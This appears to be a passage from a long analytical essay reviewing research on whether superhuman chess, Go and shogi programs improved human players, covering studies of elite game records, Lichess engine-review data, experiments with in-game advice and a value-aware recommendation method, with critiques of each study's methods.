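Players gained mainly when the best machine on sale was stronger than they were. The first models played like amateurs at best and later ones like grandmasters, so weaker players benefited first and stronger players later. When Gaessler and Piezunka reran the analysis with the ratings raised artificially by 250 or 500 points, the effect shrank, as expected if the machines' actual strength mattered. Players in countries with few chess events also gained more, and players with access entered fewer tournaments. Both results fit their explanation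 that the machines replaced human training partners who were hard to find. The researchers quote Vladimir Kramnik, who grew up in Russia without strong electronic sparring partners, opening databases or other aids that players now take for granted.

The machines made fewer careless mistakes than people do, so Gaessler and Piezunka also asked whether training on them left players worse at punishing human blunders. They counted a move as a blunder if its centipawn loss was in the largest tenth. An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by 32 percentage points for players without access and by just under 30 for players with it. *How Much Can AI Improve Human Performance?*, their summary for general readers, describes machine-trained players as "less proficient at recognizing and capitalizing on human errors". The difference is consistent with that description, but it is less than a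 tenth of the gain from a blunder. After a blunder, players with access were still about 5 percentage points more likely to win than players without it. They may also have gained less from blunders because they were stronger and needed them less.

The study records where players lived but not whether they owned a chess computer, so it probably understates the effect on those who did. For most of the period, the machines were weaker than the best humans and served mainly as practice opponents. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that having an opponent who is always available helps people improve, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of advice from a machine that is stronger than any human.

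### A sudden arrival in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Until the mid-2010s, the best programs played at amateur level. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five games.

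DeepMind published an article about AlphaGo's algorithm but did not release the program. In February 2017, Gian-Carlo Pascutto's Go program Leela adopted similar methods and became the first superhuman program that anyone could use. Its open-source successor, Leela Zero, followed in October. Both are distinct from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In under two years, Go professionals had gone from having no program worth their attention to having one that none of them could beat.

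Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program. For every position it simulated 10,000 game patterns, or 58 billion altogether, and from these it chose its own move and estimated the winning chances after that move and after the human one. The researchers then calculated

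decision quality = 100 − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the human's move)

with both rates in percent. If the program's move would have left a player with a 52 percent chance and the move they played left them with 49, the move scores 97. This is the win-probability loss used in chess, subtracted from 100. The researchers scored only the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player, because earlier work had found most of the learning there.

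Shin and colleagues then estimated how quality changed from year to year, comparing each player's games with that same player's earlier and later games so that a change in who was playing would not count as an improvement. Quality was almost flat for 66 years and rose steeply after 2016 and 2017. The flat period surprised the researchers, and it differs from chess, where play improved through most of the twentieth century. They noticed a slight rise and fall in the quality of the first ten moves during the 1980s. They speculate that players had found better openings but dropped them because nobody could tell how good the openings were.

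*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, by Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), examines the turning point more closely. It uses Leela Zero to score 749,190 moves, the first 30 in each of 24,973 major games that 1,241 professionals played from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's release in February 2017, the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards the loss was 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of about 30 percent. Over a player's 15 moves in this part of the game, that improvement adds up to about 11 points. In the paper's fitted trend, the gain was only about 0.2 points in the first quarter after the release and grew by roughly 0.12 points each quarter after that.

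Moves that lost 10 points or more became a third less frequent, and the largest single mistake in the opening shrank by 22 percent. Professionals also chose the program's top move more often. Choi and colleagues take this to confirm that players were learning from the program. It is good evidence that the moves came from the program, but players could also have matched it more often just by imitating it.

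Deference is a much less plausible explanation, because professionals are not allowed to consult a program during a match, though some have. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed the games of a 13-year-old professional who confessed to using one in an online match in September 2020. Her moves lost an average of 1.02 points in that game and 2.35 in her 51 others. But professionals had been improving for about three years before the pandemic moved such matches online.

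### Soldiers without the program

Lee's defeat might have improved professional Go even if nobody had released a program. It shocked players, and Lee said AlphaGo had made him realise he must study more. Professionals could have improved simply by studying harder or feeling free to question conventional moves.

Shin, Kim and Kim have two kinds of evidence against this, both from 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. One is when the players improved. After AlphaGo's victory, they could study its moves, including 50 games it had played against itself, but the quality of their play hardly changed. It improved clearly only after Leela Zero appeared in October 2017, eight months later than the date Choi and colleagues use. The slow early gains that Choi and colleagues found are compatible with the later date.

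The other comparison comes from military service. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, so some professional Go players were in the army when the programs came out. They lived on base, had short leave every other month and played in at most one tournament a month. They had neither the time nor a powerful enough computer to study with the programs. But they had presumably heard about AlphaGo, so if the news itself caused other players to improve, they should have improved as well.

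The soldiers' average loss per move did not change significantly over the period. After the open-source release, players outside the army reduced theirs by 0.28 points more than the soldiers did (standard error 0.09). Between AlphaGo's victory and the release, the difference was 0.08 points (standard error 0.13), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Army life itself could have harmed the soldiers' play. To check, Shin, Kim and Kim looked at professionals who were serving in 2015, before AlphaGo, and found no significant effect on the quality of their moves. That estimate has a margin of error of about 0.18 points either way, which is large compared with the 0.28 points they attribute to the programs. Serving in 2018 also differed from serving in 2015 because openings were changing fast by then, and soldiers missed the conversations and practice games in which other professionals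 shared what they had found. The comparison makes it unlikely that news of AlphaGo's victory was enough to explain the improvement, but it doesn't show how much players learned from the software and how much from colleagues who used it.

Shin, Kim and Kim also conclude that players learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone. The open-source tools showed much more than AlphaGo's games had. They listed several candidate moves with the winning chance of each, displayed the likely continuation, and responded to any alternative move the user wanted to try, but they didn't give reasons for any of it. The tools may have helped because professionals could load their own recent games and find out where they went wrong, which they couldn't do with AlphaGo's games.

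### Younger players in Go and shogi

Choi and colleagues have no group of players without access to the programs, so they compare professionals younger than 27 with older ones, expecting the younger players to have used the programs more. The two groups had similar trends before Leela's release. Afterward, the younger players' loss per move fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than the older players' did, and the share of their moves that matched the program's first choice rose by 3 percentage points more. Older players used the programs too, so these figures understate the full effect.

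The researchers also find larger gains in China and South Korea than in Japan, where they believe professionals had less exposure. They base this belief partly on Google searches for AlphaGo, which are a poor measure in China because Google is blocked there.

Weaker professionals improved slightly more than stronger ones. The bottom fifth cut their losses by up to 49 percent and the top tenth by up to 45. Choi and colleagues contrast this with the chess computers, which helped only players weaker than the machine. The two findings seem consistent to me, because a program that is stronger than everyone can help everyone. Crazy Stone, an earlier Go program released in 2015, was far weaker than professionals and had no visible effect on their moves, as one would expect from the chess result.

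Game results, which don't depend on a program's scoring, give some support. Younger players won 53.1 percent of their games against older ones before Leela and 58.5 percent afterwards. Adjusting for ranking and other differences reduces the increase to 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves account for only about a fifth of that. The rest may come from better play later in the game, or from younger players improving as they normally would before their peak.

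Shogi, or Japanese chess, shows a similar pattern by age. Fewer than one professional game in a hundred ends in a draw. In 2013 a professional lost to a program for the first time, and in 2017 the holder of the Meijin, the most prestigious title, lost both games of a match against one. Yamamura and Hayashi (2022), in *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity*, compare professional results from 1968–1989, 1990–2012 and 2013–2019. Players won less as they aged in all three periods, but the decline was steepest in the last, when each extra year of age lowered the win rate of the player moving first by about 2.2 percentage points. The decline used to level off among older players, but it no longer did after 2013.

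The age at which players turned professional seemed to matter less than before. Yamamura and Hayashi treat an early debut as a sign of innate ability and conclude that AI substitutes for talent. They cite Akira Watanabe, a holder of several major titles, who said that establishing a new standard sequence used to take about ten years and now takes a day.

The age result is more convincing than the talent result, because an early debut reflects coaching and opportunity as well as talent. The curves that compare the periods leave out estimates that were not statistically significant, which treats them as zero. The last period is only seven years long, so its estimates are more likely to fall short of significance, and some of the apparent levelling could come from leaving them out. The study also measures wins rather than the quality of moves, and it uses dates in place of access to programs.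 Win rates would look the same whether older players learned less from the machines or had more knowledge that the machines made obsolete.

### Whether the new moves were the players' own

Shin and colleagues (the 2023 study) make a larger claim than that moves improved. They suggest that AI led players to try new things, and that this is partly why they played better. To measure novelty, they compared each game with all the earlier ones in their collection and found the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before:

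novelty = 60 − number of the first new move

A game scores 50 if its first nine moves had been played in sequence before but its tenth had never followed them. The index should fall over time because the number of known sequences keeps growing, so players take more moves to reach a new one. It did fall for decades, then rose sharply after the superhuman programs arrived.

To see how novelty related to quality, the researchers compared the first new move of each game with all other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. The table shows the results in percentage points of winning chance, relative to a baseline of zero for the other moves played before superhuman AI.

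| | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

New moves improved almost twice as much as the rest, a link that Shin and colleagues emphasise. But they started out worse and were still slightly worse afterwards, so playing more of them would not in itself raise the average. Each game also has only one such move. Spread over 60 moves, its additional gain of about half a point is less than 0.01 points a move, a tiny part of the overall improvement. Leaving known paths early might help indirectly, by leading to positions that players handle better, but the comparison doesn't test this. The title of the paper is stronger than its evidence, since the researchers themselves list it as an open question whether novelty caused any of the improvement.

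It is also unclear whether the players or the program came up with the new moves. A professional who memorises a surprising reply from KataGo and then plays it in a game adds a new sequence to the human record without having invented it. Shin and colleagues call this possibility the memorisation hypothesis and try to rule it out in several ways.

The researchers removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 percent of the total, and found that the remaining moves had improved about as much as the full set. New moves that differed from KataGo's choice also came earlier in the game than before. These results rule out the simplest kind of copying. However, programs display several good candidates, and different programs prefer different moves, so the remaining moves could still include some that players had memorised from KataGo's second choice or Leela Zero's first.

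The quality of play also rose for moves 21 to 50, even though 99 percent of games had become unique by move 21 and nobody could still be reciting a whole game. It rose, too, for replies made just after the opponent had departed from the program's line. These results are strong evidence against rote learning of complete sequences. They are weaker evidence against copying on a smaller scale, because much of a Go opening consists of local exchanges in the corners, and a player can reproduce one of these from memory even when the position on the whole board is new. Players can also prepare answers to an opponent's likely departures, since the tools respond to any move the user enters.

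In the most direct check, the researchers generated 600,000 moves of KataGo-style play between programs and inserted them into the record just before 2016, so that a human move repeating one of these sequences would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed. But 600,000 moves make at most 10,000 openings of 60 moves, and all of them show programs playing each other, while professionals study how programs play against people. Once a player makes a move that a program would not, the program's answer will usually be missing from the inserted games, so a copied answer will still count as new.

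The improvement was concentrated early in the game. Choi and colleagues report that the younger players' additional gain averaged 0.20 points a move over the first 30 moves and 0.05 over the first 180. The second average includes the first 30 moves, so the gain over the other 150 was only about 0.02 points a move. Shin, Kim and Kim likewise found improvement up to about move 50 and none between moves 51 and 140. Choi and colleagues argue that players have the most to learn from a program at the start, where uncertainty is greatest, because they cannot calculate far enough to judge a move and used to rely on convention. That is plausible, but the opening is also the part of the game that recurs most often, which makes it the easiest to copy.

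Professionals probably learned things they could apply in unfamiliar openings, such as which corner exchanges are favourable and which areas of the board are urgent. There is little sign that this improved their play in the complicated fighting that follows. The case that they became more creative is even weaker. If every professional adopted the same few machine openings, their games would differ from those of 1950 to 2015 but become more like one another. Researchers have reported that openings have become less varied among online chess players.

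### Why elite chess shows no such jump

Professional Go play improved within about two years, while the accuracy of the best chess players rose gradually, with no clear break. Part of the difference comes from how quickly the programs overtook human players. Chess computers took almost thirty years to go from amateur level to surpassing the world champion, so they overtook weaker players years before stronger ones. If people learn mainly from machines that are stronger than they are, different chess players should have improved in different years. Go programs overtook almost the whole profession at once, so the same total amount of learning would appear as a gradual rise in chess and a sudden one in Go.

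Go professionals also had more left to correct. Their openings rested on conventions that nobody could check, because the effects of a poor move might not appear for a hundred moves or more. Grandmasters had already had superhuman engines for over a decade when neural networks reached chess. The chess equivalent of AlphaGo's arrival in 2016 is therefore the mid-2000s, when engines first overtook the best humans, and comparing AlphaGo with AlphaZero because of their similar names is misleading.

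The researchers also measured different parts of the game. Bilalić and colleagues discard the first ten moves by each side, about a quarter of a 40-move chess game. In Go, the improvement lies almost entirely within the first 50 moves, which is also about a quarter of an average professional game. If the Go researchers had followed the chess convention and dropped those moves, they would have found almost no improvement. Scoring the first ten moves of elite chess games might also reveal a jump, but it would be even harder than in Go to tell how much of it came from memory.

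## What 52,000 online players did with engine review

Elite game records and natural experiments seldom show which players used a program. On Lichess, anyone with an account can ask the site's servers to run Stockfish over a finished game, and the game's page then shows that someone did. Riedl and Bogert used these records in *Who Benefits from AI?* (2026) to study 52,251 people and more than five years of play. They conclude that asking for AI feedback did not in itself make people play better, and that the feedback made openings on the site less varied. The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than you might expect from such a large dataset.

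### How the researchers observed requests

Lichess shows that a game has been analysed but not who requested the analysis. Riedl and Bogert therefore used only games against bots, computer players with their own accounts on the site. A bot doesn't study its games, so its human opponent almost certainly made the request. Users can also request analysis of strangers' games, but according to Lichess' *Changelog (2020)* these requests count double against a user's limit, and few people would use them on an unknown amateur's practice game. Riedl and Bogert found 129 bots in September 2022 and collected the rated games that people had played against them, up to each person's 50th, for a total of 403,010.

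A bigger problem is that the researchers couldn't observe some of the engine use. Lichess' *Thousands of Stockfish analysers* distinguishes the server analysis, which stays on the game's page for everyone, from a copy of Stockfish that runs in the player's own browser and leaves no record on the game. A player who carefully reviews a loss with the browser engine appears in the data as someone who didn't review it. Misclassifying players this way makes the two groups look more alike than they are, which tends to push any estimated benefit towards zero.

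A request also doesn't show what the player did with the result. Lichess' *Recent Improvements* describes a feature called "Learn from your mistakes", which lets players retry the positions they misplayed. Someone who works through every error this way counts the same as someone who glances at the graph and leaves. Riedl and Bogert expect this difference to matter a great deal, but they can't measure it.

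### Who asks, and after which games

Players asked for feedback on 15 percent of their games. They asked about 21 percent of the games they won or drew and 11 percent of those they lost, according to the researchers' fitted model. Stronger players were less inclined to avoid reviewing their losses. A player rated about 300 points higher than another had roughly 23 percent higher odds of asking about a lost game, but almost the same odds of asking about a win or draw.

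The model compares each player's games with their other games, so it excludes players who asked for engine review of all or none of their games. These estimates, and the main ones on learning, therefore come from 8,304 players.

Riedl and Bogert then asked whether losing itself makes players less likely to review a game. A bored or tired player is more likely to lose and also less likely to study the game afterwards, so the loss may not be the reason for skipping the review. When they adjusted for this, the coefficient for losing went from −1.62 to +0.14, which would mean that players are slightly more likely to review games they lost. I would not rely much on this reversal. The adjusted estimate has a standard error of 1.27, nine times its size, and in a second version of the model it is −0.06. Riedl and Bogert mark both estimates as statistically significant, arguing that resampled estimates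 can fall consistently on one side of zero even when their spread is wide, but here the two versions fall on opposite sides.

### How the learning gain disappears

To test whether feedback helped, the researchers predicted a player's accuracy in each game from the number of times the player had already asked for feedback. They adjusted for rating, experience, the opponent and each player's own average level. The last adjustment prevents a false gain from players who are always keen and always play well, but self-selection can still occur within one player's history. Someone who gets enthusiastic about chess in March may ask for more feedback and also play better that month, without either causing the other.

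Riedl and Bogert used a control function to separate the effect of feedback from that of motivation. They first predicted whether a player would ask for feedback, using two things they considered unrelated to enthusiasm: whether the player had discovered the feature yet, and how many games other people had analysed that day, which should drop when the servers have trouble. They then subtracted the prediction from what the player actually did. A player who asks when the model predicts otherwise is presumably keener than usual, so the remainder stands in for motivation. They added it to the accuracy equation, along with a similar remainder from a model that predicts losses. If motivation produced the gain in accuracy, the remainders should account for it.

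| Change in accuracy points per earlier request | Before the adjustment | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All requests | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Requests after losses | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Requests after wins and draws | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Even before the researchers adjusted anything, the gain in accuracy was small. Ten reviewed losses would have added half a point, while the standard deviation between games is 6.5 points. Across all requests together, the gain was zero.

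In the first version of the paper, from September 2024, Riedl and Bogert reported that feedback on losses helped players and feedback on wins hurt them. In the latest version, they keep both estimates but attribute them to self-selection, although a few passages still describe feedback on losses as effective. An appendix gives unadjusted results for games against people, in which each reviewed loss was associated with a gain of 0.15 points (standard error 0.07). In games against bots, the gain per reviewed loss is 0.11 points when the analysis covers each player's first 30 games, but 0.03 when it covers the first 70.

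The adjustment has two weaknesses. The researchers date a player's discovery of the feature from the player's first use of it, and someone who has just become serious about chess is likely to go looking for it, so discovery probably isn't independent of motivation. The other predictor, requests by other people on the same day, has only a small effect.

The remainder from the loss model is more troubling. An unexpected loss goes with accuracy 5.17 points lower, which is unsurprising if the loss and the accuracy score come from the same game, as they appear to. But a player who has learned from feedback should make better moves and so lose less often than predicted. The analysis would then attribute some of the effect of real learning to the remainder.

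It is fair to conclude that these data contain no good evidence of a benefit from requesting feedback. Riedl and Bogert go further, writing that motivated players would have learned just as much without it, but nobody observed this. They never measured motivation, and the remainder contains everything else their model leaves out. Elsewhere they leave open whether feedback is uniquely useful or one of several ways a keen player could improve. The period was also short, since players took 53 days on average to reach 50 games against bots. Riedl and Bogert also did not assign feedback at random, whereas other researchers randomly assigned engine help in a twelve-week course that INSEAD Knowledge describes.

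### The widening skill gap

Riedl and Bogert also conclude that access to feedback widens the gap between strong and weak players. They split players at the median rating and used a generalised random forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how an effect varies from person to person. Each request for feedback was associated with a gain of 0.037 accuracy points in the stronger half and 0.021 in the weaker half. In their view, stronger and more motivated players ask for feedback more often and are more willing to examine their losses, so an early advantage grows.

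The researchers did not adjust these estimates for self-selection. If feedback has no effect, as their adjusted results imply, removing it would not change the gap. They argue that the observed pattern determines how the distribution of skill develops, whether or not feedback causes it. That may be true, but if feedback isn't the cause, then motivation widens the gap and feedback is only correlated with the widening.

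The difference is small. A player who requests reviews of about 15 percent of 50 games makes seven or eight requests, enough for the stronger half to gain about 0.12 accuracy points more than the weaker half. The forest also estimates gains in both halves, whereas the ordinary regression found none overall, so the two methods disagree even before any correction. Evidence from other settings suggests that weaker players benefit more. Weaker Go professionals improved slightly more than stronger ones after superhuman programs arrived, and the apparent gains in tournament chess after the pandemic were smaller at higher ratings.

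### Measuring the variety of openings

For the second part of the study, the researchers labelled each game with its code from the *Encyclopaedia of Chess Openings*, a standard catalogue. They then used the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, to calculate how evenly each day's games were spread over the codes. The coefficient is 0 when every opening is equally common and approaches 1 when one opening out of many accounts for nearly all the games, so they measured variety as 1 minus the coefficient.

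Suppose there were only four openings, A to D, and people played 100 games a day.

| Games with A, B, C and D | Gini coefficient | Variety (1 − Gini) | Chance that two random games share an opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 1 | about 25% |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | about 30% |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | about 52% |

The last column is included because Riedl and Bogert describe their measure as the chance that two games from the same day have the same opening. That chance is different from the measure they used, and it rises when variety falls. The description is probably a slip, but if they had calculated the measure that way, their result would mean the opposite of what they report. The measure also depends on whether openings that nobody played on a given day count as zeros. If they don't, a day on which every game had the same opening would get the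 maximum score of 1.

Riedl and Bogert describe the series as covering the entire platform, but it seems to contain only games against bots. They start it on 27 November 2020 because earlier days had fewer than 100 games, whereas Lichess hosts about three million games a day. In games against bots, a program chooses half the moves, so if a bot with a narrow repertoire became popular, measured variety could fall without any person changing what they play.

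### Forty-two updates as natural experiments

Players who had asked for more feedback used less varied openings as a group, with a correlation of −0.59 between past requests and variety. However, group size may explain part of this, because there are presumably fewer heavy users, and a few people with favourite openings will produce less variety than a larger group.

To look for a cause, the researchers used 42 updates to the site between 2020 and 2023. They classed 24 as related to feedback because the release notes contained the word "analysis", and the other 18 as unrelated. They compared variety in the 15 days before and after each update, then repeated the comparison with 30-day periods. The unrelated updates served as a benchmark for effects that any update might have, such as drawing attention to the site. They also picked 100 dates at random, around which nothing should have happened.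 The table gives the changes in variety, measured in standard deviations of its daily values.

| | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After feedback-related updates | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| After unrelated updates | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| After random dates | −0.06 | −0.04 |

If daily variety follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 standard deviations takes an average day from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. The gap between the two kinds of update is larger, at 0.33 standard deviations in the shorter window and 0.44 in the longer one. Riedl and Bogert attribute the rise after unrelated updates to better puzzles and training tools, which show players many kinds of position. The fall of 0.06 around random dates (standard error 0.03) is not negligible beside the main effect of 0.14 (standard error 0.07), though they call it near zero.

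Sorting updates by whether their notes contain the word "analysis" is a rough method, because most updates bundle many changes. On 30 November 2020, Lichess moved its server analysis to a version of Stockfish with a neural network, which is the sort of event the researchers wanted. The update of 16 December raised the limit on requests for analysis, but it also changed the trial version of a new puzzle system, and the researchers attribute greater variety to that kind of feature. On 30 December the site introduced a new version of Fishnet, the software that runs the server analysis, but the rule would class this update as unrelated because its notes don't contain the word.

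These updates are also so close together that the days after one overlap with the days before the next. The researchers widened their margins of error to allow for this, but that doesn't separate the effects of neighbouring updates. Some dates may be unreliable, since Lichess admitted at the end of 2022 that it had been "slacking on keeping the changelog in sync". The estimates also link updates directly to openings and don't measure whether more players asked for feedback after an update improved it.

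Even if the local effects are real, they don't establish a long-run decline. If every change had been permanent, the 24 feedback-related updates would together have lowered variety by about 3.4 standard deviations on the 15-day estimates, and the 18 unrelated ones would have raised it by about as much, leaving no net change. The 30-day estimates would give a net fall of 3.4 standard deviations. If the changes faded after a few weeks, neither total describes the long-run trend. A plot of variety over the whole two and a half years would be better evidence.

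The researchers propose that feedback works by leading individuals to specialise and directing many of them towards the same choices. Doubling a player's past feedback requests was associated with about 3 percent higher odds of repeating an opening from the previous five games, and the association was stronger for better players. The researchers did not give this result the correction that removed the learning gain, though it needs one just as much, because a player who decides to master an opening will both repeat it and review the games.

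### Worse variety or better openings

Less variety would do little harm if players had only given up bad openings. Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out. They reply that the decline is concentrated among players who used feedback, but those are the players one would expect to drop bad openings first. Their finding that feedback didn't improve play is a better argument against it, although accuracy over a whole game only partly reflects the choice of opening. A direct test would compare the engine's evaluations of positions reached from the openings players abandoned and the ones they adopted. The researchers may already have most of the data for this, since they have scored 70 million moves with Stockfish.

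Players also converge by copying one another. In *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023) studied 3.4 million games played from 1971 to 2019 by players rated 2000 or higher. Their starting model was random copying, in which players choose a move in proportion to its popularity the year before. If 60 percent of players answered a position with a certain move last year, the model predicts 60 percent this year, apart from random variation. They then looked for departures from the model in three opening positions, using games from 1980 onwards.

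In the Caro-Kann Defence, players gradually gave up an early exchange of pawns that was producing poor results. Engines also rate the alternative, advancing the pawn, higher, so the loss of variety probably improved play. In the Najdorf Sicilian, a small pawn move on the side of the board (h3) spread faster than random copying would explain, and its spread was linked to how well the world's top 50 players scored with it. Lappo and colleagues take this as a sign that players were imitating the elite. But strong engines introduced moves of this type, and top players often have teams who study engine suggestions. A player who saw h3 win in a famous tournament and then checked it with an engine would look the same in their model as one who simply copied it.

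Their study therefore can't show how much copying would occur without engines, but it does suggest how widely players sample earlier games. The popularity of moves varied more from year to year than it would have if everyone had copied from all of the previous year's games. The variation was consistent with players sampling about 22 percent of those games when answering a first move by the queen's pawn, 30 percent in the Caro-Kann and 45 percent in the Najdorf. These figures are inferred from the variation, and nobody observed which games the players had studied.

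Clearer examples of players converging on the same openings come from history, without superhuman engines. Lappo and colleagues mention that almost every game of the 1927 world championship match began with the Queen's Gambit Declined, and that the Berlin Defence became popular after Kramnik used it to win the title in 2000. Amateurs today can also follow fashion without asking for a review, because the Lichess opening explorer shows which moves other people play.

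Among masters, engines may even encourage variety. After White opens with the queen's pawn, players chose both of Black's main replies more often than random copying predicts when those replies were less common, and less often when they were more common. The departures were small, at most 1.9 percentage points, and a move whose popularity fluctuates around a stable level would show a similar pattern. Lappo and colleagues call the pattern anti-conformity and suggest that engine preparation may be the reason, since opponents are likely to have studied popular lines most deeply. Professional Go players also began to leave known sequences earlier once they had superhuman programs. A player who practises against a bot has no such reason to vary, because the bot doesn't prepare for its opponents.

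## Experiments with advice during a game

Lichess users chose when to ask for engine analysis, and they got it only after the game. In an experiment, researchers can choose which games include help and give it while the player is still thinking. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues did this with about 300 players from 55 countries, as they describe in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*. The players ranged from amateurs to elite professionals, and 36 held official master titles.

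The players played full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI tool named the best move at certain critical moments (action signals). In others, it only flagged those moments (attention signals). In the rest, the players had no help.

Players did better with either signal than with none. Action signals, which give the player the answer, improved the flagged move more than attention signals did. But on the moves that followed, where they had no guidance, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. After an attention signal, players slowed down and thought harder, which improved both the flagged move and the moves after it. The article doesn't give the size of these effects.

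A warning that there was something to find (an attention signal) gave expert players over 70 percent of the benefit of being shown the move (an action signal). Less experienced players benefited less from the warnings and often needed to see the move. This makes sense because a master who knows there is something to find will often find it, while a beginner may still miss it.

Knowing when to think hard also seems to be part of chess skill, and an attention signal provides that knowledge. Mondal and Traczyk, in *Adaptive decision making in the wild*, found that winners played the best move more often than their opponents did in highly critical positions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a mistake in a critical position often loses the game.

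If the 70 percent covers whole games and not only the flagged moves, even experts did better when the tool showed them the move. The later mistakes would then have reduced the value of the advice without cancelling it.

### Why players did worse after good advice

Poulidis and colleagues think that action signals interrupt players' thinking and reduce their effort, which leaves them less prepared for what comes next. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

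The name "uncharted waters" suggests another cause. An engine's best move can lead to a position that the player would never have chosen and doesn't understand. For example, a player who was about to retreat a knight is told to sacrifice it, and from the next move on has to make the sacrifice work without the engine's help.

Either cause could produce these results. A player who accepts a move without calculating skips analysis that would also have covered the next few moves, so they will be slower later, when they have to do it. A player in an unfamiliar position will also be slow, because the position is hard for them. Long thinking times are a poor measure of effort. Faster decisions tend to be better in professional tournaments, according to AlphaGalileo's *Complex decisions*. A likely reason is that players take longest over the positions they find hardest.

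The longer thinking times are evidence against one version of the effort explanation, in which players stay lazy after the signal and rush their next moves. Players played better after attention signals, but this doesn't show which cause is responsible, because they had both done the analysis and chosen the position themselves.

The scoring method may also contribute. The same centipawn loss lowers a player's winning chances more in a level position than in a bad one, so if good advice brings a player back to equality, their play could seem to get worse just because the position is now level.

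*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. Unfamiliar positions can't explain that result, because accepting a prediction about one claim doesn't make the next claim harder to check. Reduced effort is therefore a plausible cause of the decline in chess too, but the experiment can't show how much of the decline is due to it.

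The games from the chess experiment could help show whether reduced effort or unfamiliar positions better explain the decline. The action signal must sometimes have been the move that the player was going to make anyway. In those cases, the advice didn't make the position any less familiar, so a decline would point to reduced effort. Nobody can be certain what a player was about to do, but a model of human play such as Maia can estimate how likely someone with a given rating was to choose the move. If the decline occurs mostly after moves that such players rarely choose, unfamiliar positions are the better explanation.

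A new experiment could separate the causes better. Researchers would let players choose a move, then replace it with the engine's. The players would have thought about their move but would still face a position they hadn't planned for.

### Recommending a move the player can follow up

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of unfamiliar positions. An ordinary engine recommends the move that is best if play is perfect from then on, but the player has to make the following moves and will make some of them badly. The researchers therefore recommend the move with the best expected result given how this player is likely to continue, which they call value-aware advice.

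The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how to choose actions in sequence. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that a player makes move a in position s. The value V_π(s) is the average final score if the game continues under that policy. Q_π(s, a) is the average final score if the player makes move a now and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation connects the value of a position to the values of the positions that can follow it:

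Q_π(s, a) = average of [R(s, a) + V_π(s′)]

V_π(s) = Σ π(a|s) × Q_π(s, a)

Here s′ is the next position, the sum runs over all legal moves, and R is the immediate reward, which in chess is zero until the game ends. A perfect player always picks a move with the highest value, so for them the second line becomes

V\*(s) = max Q\*(s, a)

where the star stands for perfect play. Human players sometimes pick worse moves. Their value V_H(s) is then an average over good and bad choices, and it is lower than the value of their best option.

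Suppose a helper may replace one move in the game. The human makes all the later moves, so the expected score after the replacement is Q_H(s, a), by definition. The gain over leaving the player alone is

Δ(s, a) = Q_H(s, a) − V_H(s)

The best recommendation is the move with the largest Q_H. An average can't exceed its largest term, so this move never lowers the player's expected score. The ordinary engine recommends the move with the largest Q\*, which may lower it. If the player is perfect, the two kinds of adviser agree, and neither improves the player's expected score.

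In the following invented position, a sacrifice wins by force and every other move leads to a draw with perfect play. To keep the numbers simple, assume this player never draws.

| Move | Score with perfect play | This player's winning chance | How often the player chooses it | Gain from recommending it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sacrifice | 1.00 | 0.45 | 10% | −0.095 |
| Quiet move | 0.50 | 0.60 | 50% | +0.055 |
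| Other moves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 40% | −0.045 |

Without help, the player wins 0.10 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.545 of the time. The ordinary engine's advice to play the sacrifice is correct, but it lowers the player's chance of winning to 0.45. The value-aware adviser recommends the quiet move, which raises the chance to 0.60.

The 45 percent could arise if the sacrifice works only when the player finds four more exact moves and they find each with a probability of 0.82, since 0.82⁴ is about 0.45. A player who finds each move with a probability above 0.88 would win more than 60 percent of the time after the sacrifice. The value-aware adviser would recommend it to them if they won no more than 60 percent of the time with the quiet move.

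The best recommendation also depends on how much more help the player will get. If the adviser could supply two of those four moves, the first player would need to find only two, and their chance would rise to 0.82², or 0.67. The sacrifice would then be the better choice, unless two more pieces of advice were worth almost as much in the quiet position. The derivation is therefore exact only when the adviser may intervene once. If more interventions are allowed, Q_H is no longer the right value, because the adviser will choose some of the later moves. Narayanan and colleagues still use it as an approximation, which should be accurate when interventions are rare.

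The same quantity Δ also shows when to intervene. In a finished game, the best moment for a single intervention is the position with the largest available gain. During a game, the helper doesn't know which positions will come up, and has to weigh the gain from advising now against the chance of a better opportunity later.

Value-aware advice accounts for unfamiliar positions, but its derivation assumes that players continue as they would have without advice. If being told a move makes them stop calculating, their later moves will be worse than the formula predicts, and the formula will overstate the benefit of intervening.

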